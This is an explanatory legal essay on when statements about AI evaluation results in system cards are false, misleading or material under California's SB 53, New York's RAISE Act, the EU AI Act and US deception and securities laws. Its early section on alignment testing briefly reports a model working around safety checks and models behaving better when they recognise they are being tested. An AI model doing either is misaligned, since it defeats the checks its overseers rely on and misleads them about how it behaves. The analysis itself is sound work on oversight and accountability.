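# False Statements About AI Evaluation Results: Materiality and Standards of Knowledge

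## What AI evaluations report, and what makes a false statement unlawful

Developers of the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could cause grave harm and for signs that a model will not behave as intended. They publish the results in a system card, a document released with the model that reports its evaluations and safeguards. Some laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, now forbid developers from making false or misleading statements about the dangers of their models. Applying such a law to a system card requires working out what a given sentence asserts. This is often the hard part, because the cards mix measurements with judgements, and the sentence readers remember is usually a judgement.

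### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help make a biological weapon. The simplest kind is an exam. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, has a set of virology questions about laboratory work. An answer earns credit only if it selects every true statement on a list and no false ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), 36 expert virologists averaged 22.1% on these questions. OpenAI's current flagship scored about 61%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

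Exams mostly measure knowledge. Other evaluations give the model a long task and a computer. For example, SecureBio had GPT-6.2 Astra rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. In red teaming, people try to get harmful help out of a model and then grade what they got. Experts did this for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on its model Claude Mythos 5.1, using a scale from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median grade was 2. One chemistry expert gave the model a 0, while two others rated it level with a knowledgeable specialist, which suggests how much such grades depend on the grader.

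An alignment evaluation tests whether a model tends to behave as its developers intend, for instance without deceiving them. Anthropic ran an automated audit of Mythos 5.1's behaviour and searched records of its use inside the company. In those records, it found the model working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better as a result, a problem that mostly doesn't affect exam scores. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI itself reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the model's predecessor.

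Every score also depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts, extra training and computing time. Models often refuse dangerous questions, so scores depend on how testers count refusals too. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.4 scored 65% with no allowance for refusals and 83.8% with every refusal counted as a success. OpenAI's threshold for that test is 80%, so the same answers fall below or above it depending on the counting method. SecureBio instead excludes refused questions and warns that the resulting scores describe the questions the model answered, not the help a user could get with the safeguards running.

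### From a score to a sentence

A system card contains three kinds of claims. The measured result is what happened in the test. The inference about capability is what the developer thinks the model can do, given that result. The conclusion about risk is what the developer thinks will or won't happen once people can use the model.

All three appear in Anthropic's pages on biology for Mythos 5.1. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treats 0.80 as notable. Like other leading developers, Anthropic has a frontier AI framework, a set of published rules for managing catastrophic risk that includes capability thresholds at which stronger safeguards are required. From the virology scores and other evidence, Anthropic inferred that the model may have crossed CB-1, the threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training make existing types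 of weapons. It also inferred that the model had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for replacing the rare specialists needed to make a new type of weapon. For CB-1, it concluded that the risk of catastrophe with safeguards in place was "low, but still not negligible".

None of these steps follows from the numbers alone. Inferring a capability from the 0.81 score requires assuming that the task resembles the real work. Anthropic is increasingly concerned that this assumption may not hold for another test in the same group, because success at designing DNA that evades screening may not predict whether the design would work in biology. Inferring a risk from a capability requires a view about safeguards and attackers. The risk estimate can also change without a worse score. In the same card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing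 the uncertainty that followed recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity testing.

OpenAI's procedure looks more mechanical. Its framework has a High threshold, for meaningful help to novices with known biological threats, and a Critical threshold, which among other things covers enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran four tests for High and three for Critical, each with its own "indicative threshold". The models passed three of the four High tests, so OpenAI treated them as High as a precaution, but they passed none of the Critical tests, so it concluded that it need not treat them as Critical. In one Critical test, the model must identify which of five designed proteins binds to its target. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family, scored 7.6% on a measure that allows four attempts per problem, against a threshold of 30%.

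The 30% threshold came from a survey of 20 outside experts and the judgement of OpenAI's own specialists, so both the threshold and the sentence contain opinion. Companies can therefore set different thresholds for the same test. On the virology exam, OpenAI's threshold is 31%, roughly the score of an expert who beats 80% of other experts, while Anthropic's is 22.1%, the expert average. A model that scored 25% would exceed Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

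Sometimes a developer sets no bar for an evaluation result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complained that Anthropic's decisions on its thresholds remain "a function of vibes" and said the company should state what higher number would have triggered CB-2. He agreed with the decision itself, but his complaint matters for the law because an inference is hard to prove false when its author never said what would count against it.

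Careful developers word their claims accordingly. OpenAI calls its evaluations "a lower bound" on what GPT-5.6 can do, because better prompting or more training might bring out more. When it released GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the High safeguards anyway. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, wrote that it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. These statements are all weaker than an inability claim, which infers from a model's failure in tests that it cannot do a given thing.

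*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that a leading machine-learning conference should demand more evidence for some of these sentences. It defines a frontier AI safety claim as a published assertion about the safety, controllability or risk mitigation of a highly capable general-purpose model, where the assertion is liable to inform public governance, standards or procurement. The definition depends on how others will probably use the claim, whatever its authors intended. A model counts as highly capable if its training used more than a set amount of computation (10<sup>25</sup> operations under the EU's AI Act, 10<sup>26</sup> under California's law), but the definition also covers a paper on a smaller model if it reports any test for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or self-replication.

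Within that definition they separate descriptive claims, which report that a model achieved some score, from normative ones, which assert that it is safe enough. A claim counts as normative if the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion argues for a deployment decision, for the crossing of a threshold, or for the adequacy of a safeguard. Their list of covered claims includes assessments of dangerous capability, statements that a model is above or below a threshold, statements that the testing was sufficient to support release, and statements about the risk that remains. They also sort the claims into five types and set out what developers usually withhold for each:

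| Type of claim | Example | What readers usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness evaluation | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on a named test | The prompts, the raters' instructions, the reason for the threshold |
| Alignment improvement | Training cut toxic outputs by 80% | The reward model and the evaluation pipeline |
| Red-team summary | Outside testers found no help with weapons above the threshold | The protocol and the reason for the threshold |
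| Controllability | The model refuses 99% of attempts to trick it | The set of attempts and the scoring rules |
| Risk summary | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | A clear method and independent access |

Three of the five examples are bare percentages. Under the paper's rule, they become safety claims only when someone bases a decision on them. This seems right, since "refuses 94%" is a measurement when it appears in an appendix but an argument for release when it appears in an executive summary. For legal purposes, however, "normative" is too broad a category, because it covers both the inference about capability and the conclusion about risk, which can be wrong in different ways. Further testing can refute "the model cannot do this", but "the risk is low" may go unrefuted however many tests are run, even if nobody had grounds to claim it.

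Vishwarupe and colleagues also argue that the least evidence is disclosed for the most consequential claims. They base this on gradings ("minimal", "near zero") that are their own judgements, though they draw on published transparency scores.

### Who relies on the sentence

Regulators are one audience for AI evaluation results. Anthropic tests its models against a compliance framework that it wrote to meet California's law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it reports the findings in the system card.

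Investors have recently begun to read evaluation results too. Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October 2026, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned buyers of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its technology. The filing's discussion of risk runs to 90 pages, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). An investor who reads that a model falls below a threshold may take that as information about lawsuits, delays and the cost of safeguards.

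Customers see the scores in a shorter form. Small notes on Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* explain which results had safeguards switched on and that the models ran at their highest available effort unless otherwise noted. Readers have to consult the system card for the methods. The public mostly sees a sentence or two from the summary in the news.

Very few of these people can check what they read. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which covers 5,816 models and 101,843 results, describes reporting so inconsistent that readers cannot reliably identify what a report omits. In most cases, someone who reads a system card has only the developer's word about tests that outsiders cannot repeat.

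### The four questions

A case about a false statement depends on whether there was a statement, whether it was false or misleading, whether it was material, and what the speaker knew.

There is rarely doubt that a system card makes a statement, but it can be unclear whose statement it is. METR drafted its summary on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the text, METR approved the result, and Anthropic published it in its system card. If a sentence in the summary were false, both might be held responsible.

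A statement can be false outright, or it can be a half-truth, which is true but misleading because of what it leaves out. A developer can therefore report the measured result accurately and still mislead about the capability or the risk.

An error is material if it is important enough to affect the decision of the person or body the statement is addressed to, though the exact test varies from law to law. Many errors are immaterial. For example, Vishwarupe and colleagues include an invented claim that safety training "reduces" a model's refusal rate from 71% to 94%. The verb should be "increases", but readers can see that immediately from the figures, so the error would not change anyone's decision.

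The last factor is the speaker's state of mind. Lawyers often call a guilty state of mind "scienter". A knowing speaker is aware that the statement is false or misleading. A reckless speaker is aware of a serious risk that it is false and makes it anyway. A negligent speaker doesn't know it is false, but has taken less care than a reasonable person would in the same position. Under strict liability, the speaker is liable for a false statement regardless of knowledge or care. These standards are harder to apply to a company, because the engineer who saw the result and the manager who wrote the statement may never have spoken.

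### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 50 hard biology tasks. With one attempt per task and no tools, the model solves 5, or 10%, none of them among the 20 hardest. With ten attempts per task, it solves 19, or 38%. The developer's framework requires stronger safeguards at 30%, or 15 tasks. In the system card, the developer writes that the model "cannot meaningfully assist" with biological weapons and leaves out the ten-attempt result.

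The 10% is an honest measurement, and the small sample does not explain its distance from the threshold, because a 95% confidence interval around 5 out of 50 runs from about 3% to about 22%. The problem is the inference from that result to "cannot", which is a claim about what the model is able to do. A model that solves 19 tasks when allowed to retry can do much more than one that solves 5. The developer can reply that solving test tasks is a long way from building a weapon and that the word "meaningfully" covers the difference. That reply is harder to accept because the developer's own framework treats 30% on these tasks as the point where the danger calls for more protection.

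For the same reason, the omission looks material to a regulator who wants to know whether the developer is following its own rules, though it might not matter to a customer who wants help with bookkeeping.

The example does not say who ran the ten-attempt test or when. If the developer's staff ran it before publication and the writer of the sentence had seen the 38% result, the misstatement looks knowing. If the writer suspected that more attempts would raise the score above 30% and chose not to check, it looks reckless. If no one thought of repeated attempts, the case depends on whether a reasonable developer would have, given that OpenAI reports a four-attempt score in its own system card.

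## Laws that forbid false statements about AI risk

Several laws can apply to what a developer writes in a system card. California and New York have laws on frontier AI, and the European Union has a rule about the information that developers give its regulator. Older, general laws against deceiving governments, customers and investors also apply to AI companies. The developer in the worked example might break several of these laws or none, depending on who the sentence was written for and what the writer knew.

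### What SB 53 prohibits

Section 22757.12(e) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed on September 29, 2025, forbids frontier developers to make any "materially false or misleading statement" on the catastrophic risk that their models pose or on how they manage it. A large frontier developer also may not make one about how it implements its frontier AI framework or whether it complies with it. An exception covers any statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

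A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Independent evaluators don't normally train such models, so the ban doesn't apply to them. If a sentence METR drafted for Anthropic's system card were false, SB 53 would apply only to Anthropic.

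The Act does not define "statement" or limit the word to published documents. An interview, a blog post or a sales presentation could count as easily as a system card. The real limit is the subject. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these:

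- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Because the list includes loss of control, the ban covers claims about alignment evaluations as well as weapons. It doesn't cover a false score on an ordinary coding benchmark. The definition also excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form outside an AI model.

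In the worked example, "cannot meaningfully assist" is a statement about catastrophic risk on any sensible reading. The developer could argue that the ban covers only foreseeable and material risks, and that its statement denied there was such a risk. A court would probably reject this argument because it would exempt false denials of risk, the most dangerous kind of false statement. The 10% figure alone is harder to classify. It describes a test when it appears in a table of benchmark scores, but it is part of the argument about risk when it appears in a chapter on biological weapons.

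The California Legislature did not define "materially". The Act uses related phrases throughout ("material risk", "materially contribute", "material modification"), but they mostly concern the size of a danger or a change, so they don't help determine when an error in a statement is material. Courts will probably borrow a test from another area of law.

The ban also has no word such as "knowingly", so the speaker's state of mind matters only under the exception, which requires both a sincere belief in the statement and a reasonable basis for it. The exception doesn't cover a writer who sincerely believed "cannot" without a reasonable basis, or one who had a reasonable basis but privately thought the sentence was false. The Act leaves courts to decide how much testing makes a claim "reasonable".

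### The penalty, and who can impose it

Section 22757.15 sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it, and only a large frontier developer has to pay it. Smaller frontier developers must also obey the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, but the Act sets no penalty if they don't. Even for the smallest company subject to the penalty, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The Act doesn't explain how to count violations, so a false claim that appears in a system card, a blog post and a sales presentation might be one violation or three.

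The same section penalises a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report a serious safety incident, or comply with its own framework. The good-faith exception does not apply to these failures, so they may be easier to prove than a false statement. In the worked example, if the framework counts scores from repeated attempts, the 38% result makes it illegal to release the model without stronger safeguards, however the developer words its system card.

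Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, which they can do in a system card. Leaving out the 38% result might make the summary non-compliant. The developer would reply that every summary leaves something out, which is a fair defense for omitting a minor result but a weak one for omitting the only result above the threshold.

To use any of this, the Attorney General has to learn that the ten-attempt test exists. SB 53 helps by protecting employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General about a violation they have reasonable cause to believe happened. A developer that redacts a published document must also keep the unredacted information for five years, but that doesn't help if the result was never in the document.

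### Late changes to the California bill

SB 53 followed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts whose recommendations shaped SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release of July 9, 2025, announced the amendments that made the bill a transparency law for the largest AI companies.

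Legislators then narrowed the bill. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September 11 hearing, lists the changes made to address opponents' concerns after the committee first passed the bill. They include the good-faith exception and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Legislators also dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying.

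The exception is easier to justify than the smaller penalty. Inferences from evaluations are uncertain, so even a developer that tests carefully will sometimes be wrong. Punishing every material error would give developers a reason to publish as little as possible. The tenfold cut in the penalty, however, helps dishonest developers as much as careful ones.

The legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, a change on the committee's list that has had less attention. If an outside contractor ran the ten-attempt test and then saw a discrepancy in the system card, SB 53 would not protect that person for reporting it.

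Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, reported that OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, now wanted the state to add to it. In August 2026 the company proposed requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to secure them better. The proposal did not address false statements. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) listed AB 1405 and SB 813 among the most discussed AI bills of that year's session. These bills set up a state-recognised system of AI audits and independent verification, which might eventually expose false claims, but they are separate from SB 53 and its ban on false statements.

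### New York's move away from "knowingly"

Under New York's original RAISE Act, copied in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), a large developer could not "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about the documents the Act required. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025, having already agreed with legislators to revise it. She signed the revision, Senate Bill 8828, on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The revision takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Assembly's version of the revised text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's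 two bans and its good-faith exception almost word for word.

The revision cut the penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It is tempting to conclude that New York simply weakened its law, but the change of wording cuts both ways:

| | Original RAISE Act | Revised RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Where the statement appears | In or about documents the Act requires | Anywhere |
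| What it is about | Anything in those documents | Catastrophic risk or the developer's framework |
| Small falsehoods | Covered, if knowing | Probably not covered |
| Omissions | Named in the text | Covered only if they make a statement misleading |
| State of mind | Knowing | None stated, with a good-faith exception |

Whether a small falsehood is unlawful depends on the position of the word "materially". In the original text it came after "false", so any knowing falsehood was unlawful, however trivial. In the revised text it comes before "false or misleading" and most naturally applies to both words.

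The change in the required state of mind makes the law stricter. In the reckless version of the worked example, the writer chose not to check a suspicion. Under the original Act, New York would have had to prove that the developer knew its sentence was false, and a suspicion might not have been enough. Under the revised Act, the developer would need the good-faith exception, and avoiding an obvious test seems unlikely to count as reasonable. Even a developer that never thought of repeated attempts could lose if a court decided that it should have thought of them.

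New York also gave up a useful source of evidence when it dropped the original Act's record-keeping duty. Developers would have had to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to replicate the procedure, and to keep the records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The revision also removed the state's power under the Act to ask a court for an injunction, leaving only money penalties.

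New York's law also differs from California's in smaller ways. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* points out that New York's law has no whistleblower protections and applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. Both laws leave lawsuits over false statements to each state's attorney general, and New York's explicitly rules out private suits. In both states, the penalty applies only to large frontier developers.

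A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act "as needed". Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California's law gives no agency such a broad power. If the wording proves too vague, the New York office could presumably publish guidance on what "materially" means for an evaluation result, or require developers to report how many attempts they allowed.

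The state is preparing to enforce the law. Large developers must register with the office by January 1. It opened its registration portal in November 2026, as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

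### Whether federal law will override the states

Congress can pre-empt (override) state laws, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. President Trump wants Congress to pre-empt state AI laws. An executive order also directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California and New York laws prime targets. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so doing that would still require a court ruling or an act of Congress.

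In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, it would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), published in September, describes a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models.

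Both were drafts, and New York's preparations in November are based on its law taking effect. The House wording would clearly override SB 53 and the RAISE Act if Congress adopted it. General laws against deception might well survive because they don't target AI development, which is one reason these older laws matter.

### Information given to the European Commission

Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models that intentionally or negligently supplies it with "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The Commission, which supervises these providers, can also fine them for ignoring a request for information, refusing access to a model, or breaking the Act's other rules on general-purpose models. The Act has no general ban on false public statements about catastrophic risk.

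The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission must consider how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The rule is unusually demanding because it covers incomplete information. Suppose the Commission asks the developer in the worked example for all of its results on the 50 biology tasks, and the developer sends only the 10% result. The Commission has to show that something was missing and that the developer was at least careless, but not that the answer misled anyone. Article 101 doesn't mention materiality, though a trivial gap should lead to a small fine or none.

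It is less clear whether the rule covers information a provider volunteers, such as a published system card. Another article of the Act requires the Commission to warn providers about these fines when it formally requests information, which suggests the drafters had replies to requests in mind. However, a provider with a seriously misleading risk assessment may be breaking its separate duty to evaluate its most powerful models and assess their risks.

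The duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers until August 2, 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

### Laws against deceiving the government and the public

Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to "knowingly and willfully" make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, or to conceal a material fact through a trick or scheme. The statement need not be under oath. Individuals face up to five years in prison, so the employee who wrote the false statement could be punished personally, whereas SB 53 does not provide for penalties against employees.

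A developer could violate section 1001 if it told a federal agency testing its model that it had never tried repeated attempts, while knowing about the 38%. Publishing a system card is a weaker case, because the card may not relate to any matter the government has under way. Section 1001 does not cover careless false statements, and it is doubtful that it covers reckless ones.

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) does not have to prove intent to deceive. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. A company that sells its model partly on its safety record could therefore violate section 5 by publishing a misleading system card, even if its staff believed it. But the remedy is weak. For a first deception, the FTC usually gets an order to stop,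 and the company faces penalties of more than $50,000 per violation only if it breaks that order. Private individuals cannot sue under section 5.

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A statement can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the speaker intended. The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation, and violations add up quickly when a company repeats a claim to many people. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under this law and a related false advertising law. The trial judge had set the rate at $1,250 per violation.

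The Attorney General, district attorneys and some city attorneys can sue under the Unfair Competition Law. So can private people who have lost money or property, but they can get only restitution and injunctions. An injunction could require the developer to correct its system card, a remedy that SB 53 doesn't mention. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, cites the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, but not SB 53, on its first page.

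The Unfair Competition Law might also fill the gap that SB 53 leaves for smaller frontier developers. An "unlawful" practice under that law can be a violation of almost any other statute, even one that gives the plaintiff no right to sue. The Attorney General could therefore argue that a small developer's false statement violates SB 53 and is punishable under the Unfair Competition Law. A defendant would argue that the legislature meant to spare everyone except large developers, because SB 53's own penalty is available only in the Attorney General's lawsuits against them. But SB 53 provides that it doesn't limit remedies under existing law, which seems to favour the Attorney General.

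### Laws that protect investors

Rule 10b-5, issued by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), prohibits untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also prohibits omitting a material fact needed to keep a statement from being misleading. The statement can appear outside financial documents, so a system card could count if investors use it to value the company. The rule covers private share sales as well as trading in listed companies such as Google's parent, Alphabet.

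Investors can sue for their losses, and the SEC can sue for penalties. Both must generally show that the speaker intended to deceive or was reckless, though the Supreme Court has never decided whether recklessness is enough. In the worked example, a writer who had seen the 38% figure would risk liability if the omission mattered to investors, but one who had carelessly failed to think of repeated attempts probably would not.

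Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is much harsher, but it covers only the registration statement, the document that a company files to sell shares to the public. If that document contains a materially false or misleading statement when it takes effect, people who bought the shares can recover their losses, up to the offering price. The company is liable even if it was honest and careful, but directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by proving that they investigated reasonably.

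Anthropic's filing for a public offering has made securities law a practical matter for AI evaluations. A developer might run reasonable but inadequate tests, then state in its system card that its models remain below a dangerous threshold. California's good-faith exception would protect the developer. But if it copied that factual claim into its registration statement and the claim proved false, it could be liable to investors even if nobody at the company had been careless.

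### The laws side by side

The audience in this table is the group that each law mainly protects from deception. The penalties are maximums, and courts or regulators can impose much less.

| Law | Audience | State of mind | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Anyone | None stated; exempts statements that were in good faith and reasonable | $1 million per violation, large frontier developers only |
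| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Anyone | Same as SB 53 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large frontier developers only |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | European Commission | Intentional or negligent | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| 18 U.S.C. § 1001 | US federal government | Knowing and willful | Five years in prison, plus fines |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Consumers | None required | Usually an order first, then over $50,000 for each violation of it |
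| Unfair Competition Law (California) | Customers and the public | None required | $2,500 per violation, plus restitution and injunctions |
| Rule 10b-5 | Investors | Intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness | Investors' losses and SEC penalties; up to 20 years in prison for willful violations |
| Securities Act, section 11 | Buyers of newly registered shares | None required for the company | Investors' losses, up to the offering price |

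## When a true result still misleads

The developer in the worked example gave its model one attempt at each of 50 tasks, and the model solved 5. Every number in the system card is correct, so a regulator that objects to the card has to explain what is wrong with it. Lawyers would start by asking whether the card contains a false statement, a half-truth (true but misleading by omission) or only a pure omission. In a pure omission, the missing fact would not change the meaning of anything the speaker said. Some laws forbid only false statements, while others also forbid half-truths. Pure omissions are usually lawful unless a separate rule requires disclosure.

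### Half-truths and silence

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the difference between a half-truth and silence. Macquarie owned a company that stored liquids, including a fuel oil containing about 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule that would cap sulfur in shipping fuel at 0.5% by 2020, and Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. Two years later it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for that oil was declining. Its share price fell about 41%. Moab, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5, arguing that Macquarie had broken a separate SEC requirement to disclose known trends. The appeals court agreed that this could be enough for a fraud claim.

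The justices unanimously rejected this view. The rule's ban on omissions is tied to "statements made", so an investor must identify a statement that the omission makes misleading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert. Her other example of a half-truth was a seller who mentions two possible new roads near a property but not a third that might cut through it. The Court did not decide when a statement counts as a misleading half-truth, which is the harder question for system cards.

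California's and New York's bans also apply to a "statement", so silence alone probably doesn't violate them. To address silence, California separately requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of SB 53 that contains both rules, also requires the summaries to cover the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that redacts something must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. The New York State Legislature adopted the same structure and made failing to publish a required document a separate violation from making a misleading statement.

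This leaves a gap for smaller frontier developers, which have to publish only basic facts such as a model's release date and intended uses. A developer that got an alarming result on a biology test and never mentioned biology would probably not break either state's law. If it wrote a reassuring paragraph about biology and left out the result, the ban would apply because it would have made a statement.

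### Why the words "or misleading" matter

Patrick Thompson borrowed $110,000 from a bank and later another $109,000. After the bank failed, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) took over the debt, and its loan servicer sent him a bill for about $269,000, including interest. He disputed the bill by phone, saying that he had borrowed $110,000. A jury convicted him under a law against "knowingly" making "any false statement" to influence the FDIC. He argued that his statement was true because he had borrowed that amount. The lower courts thought this didn't matter because the statement was at least misleading.

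In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning because "false" means "not true" and some misleading statements are true. One example from the argument was a doctor who tells a patient "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" when 99 of the patients died. The justices also pointed out that Congress had written "false or misleading" into many other laws, where "or misleading" would be redundant if "false" already covered misleading statements.

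The same logic suggests that "misleading" adds something to the California and New York bans. If those laws prohibited only false statements, the developer in the worked example could defend its 10% figure by producing the test records. Because they also prohibit misleading statements, a regulator can accept the figure and still ask what a reader would conclude from it. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript of the argument, Thompson's lawyer told the justices that a false statement is untrue when compared with the objective facts, while whether a statement misleads depends on how a reasonable hearer would understand it. Regulators are likely to prefer to allege that a statement is misleading where they can. The California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI, for example, alleges that the company's assurances about monitoring its models and testing them in secure environments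 were "misleading".

The line between false and misleading statements is not sharp, because context can make a literally true sentence false. Thompson conceded that his words would have been false if he had been asked, "did you borrow $269,000?" Justice Samuel Alito, in a separate opinion, imagined a girl who has eaten twelve cookies. Her mother asks whether she ate them all, and she replies, "I ate three." In that context, he wrote, she is saying that she ate only three, which is false. If an official asked the developer for the model's highest score on the 50 tasks, "10%" would likewise be a false answer, although the same figure is true in a table of single-attempt results. The Supreme Court left it to the lower court to decide whether Thompson's statements were false in context.

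The decision may also narrow other laws. Section 1001, the general federal crime of lying to the government, covers "materially false, fictitious, or fraudulent" statements and does not use the word "misleading" either. The law firm Cadwalader's memo *Supreme Court Excludes Misleading Statements from False Statement Liability* says the ruling could affect cases under similar criminal statutes. A prosecutor who can prove only a half-truth might have to rely on section 1001's separate ban on concealment.

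### When an opinion misleads

Most of the important sentences in a system card are opinions, and an opinion is harder to call false than a test score. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied pharmacy services to nursing-home residents, said in the registration statement for a share offering that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it took kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares then sued under section 11 of the Securities Act.

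An appeals court had let the funds proceed on the theory that Omnicare's belief was wrong. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for seven justices, held that a mistaken belief was not enough. "The coffee is hot" expresses certainty, but a speaker who says "I think the coffee is hot" admits that she may be mistaken. A chief executive who says that her company's TVs have the highest resolution on the market has made a false statement if a competitor released a sharper one last month, even if she hadn't heard about it. If she says "I believe" they do, her statement is true, because she does believe it.

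An opinion can still break the law in three ways:

- **The speaker does not hold it.** Every opinion includes a factual claim about the speaker's own mind. The executive's "I believe" is false if she knows that her TVs came second. (Section 11 spares a speaker who thinks the opinion is wrong and turns out to be right by accident.)
- **It contains a false fact.** If she says she believes her TVs are the best "because we use a patented technology" that competitors lack, and the company doesn't use one, the supporting fact is false.
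- **It omits facts about its basis that a reasonable reader would expect.** A company that writes "we believe our conduct is lawful" may mislead investors if it never consulted a lawyer, if its lawyers advised the opposite, or if it knew that the federal government disagreed. An investor expects the opinion to rest on some real inquiry and to fit fairly with the information the company has.

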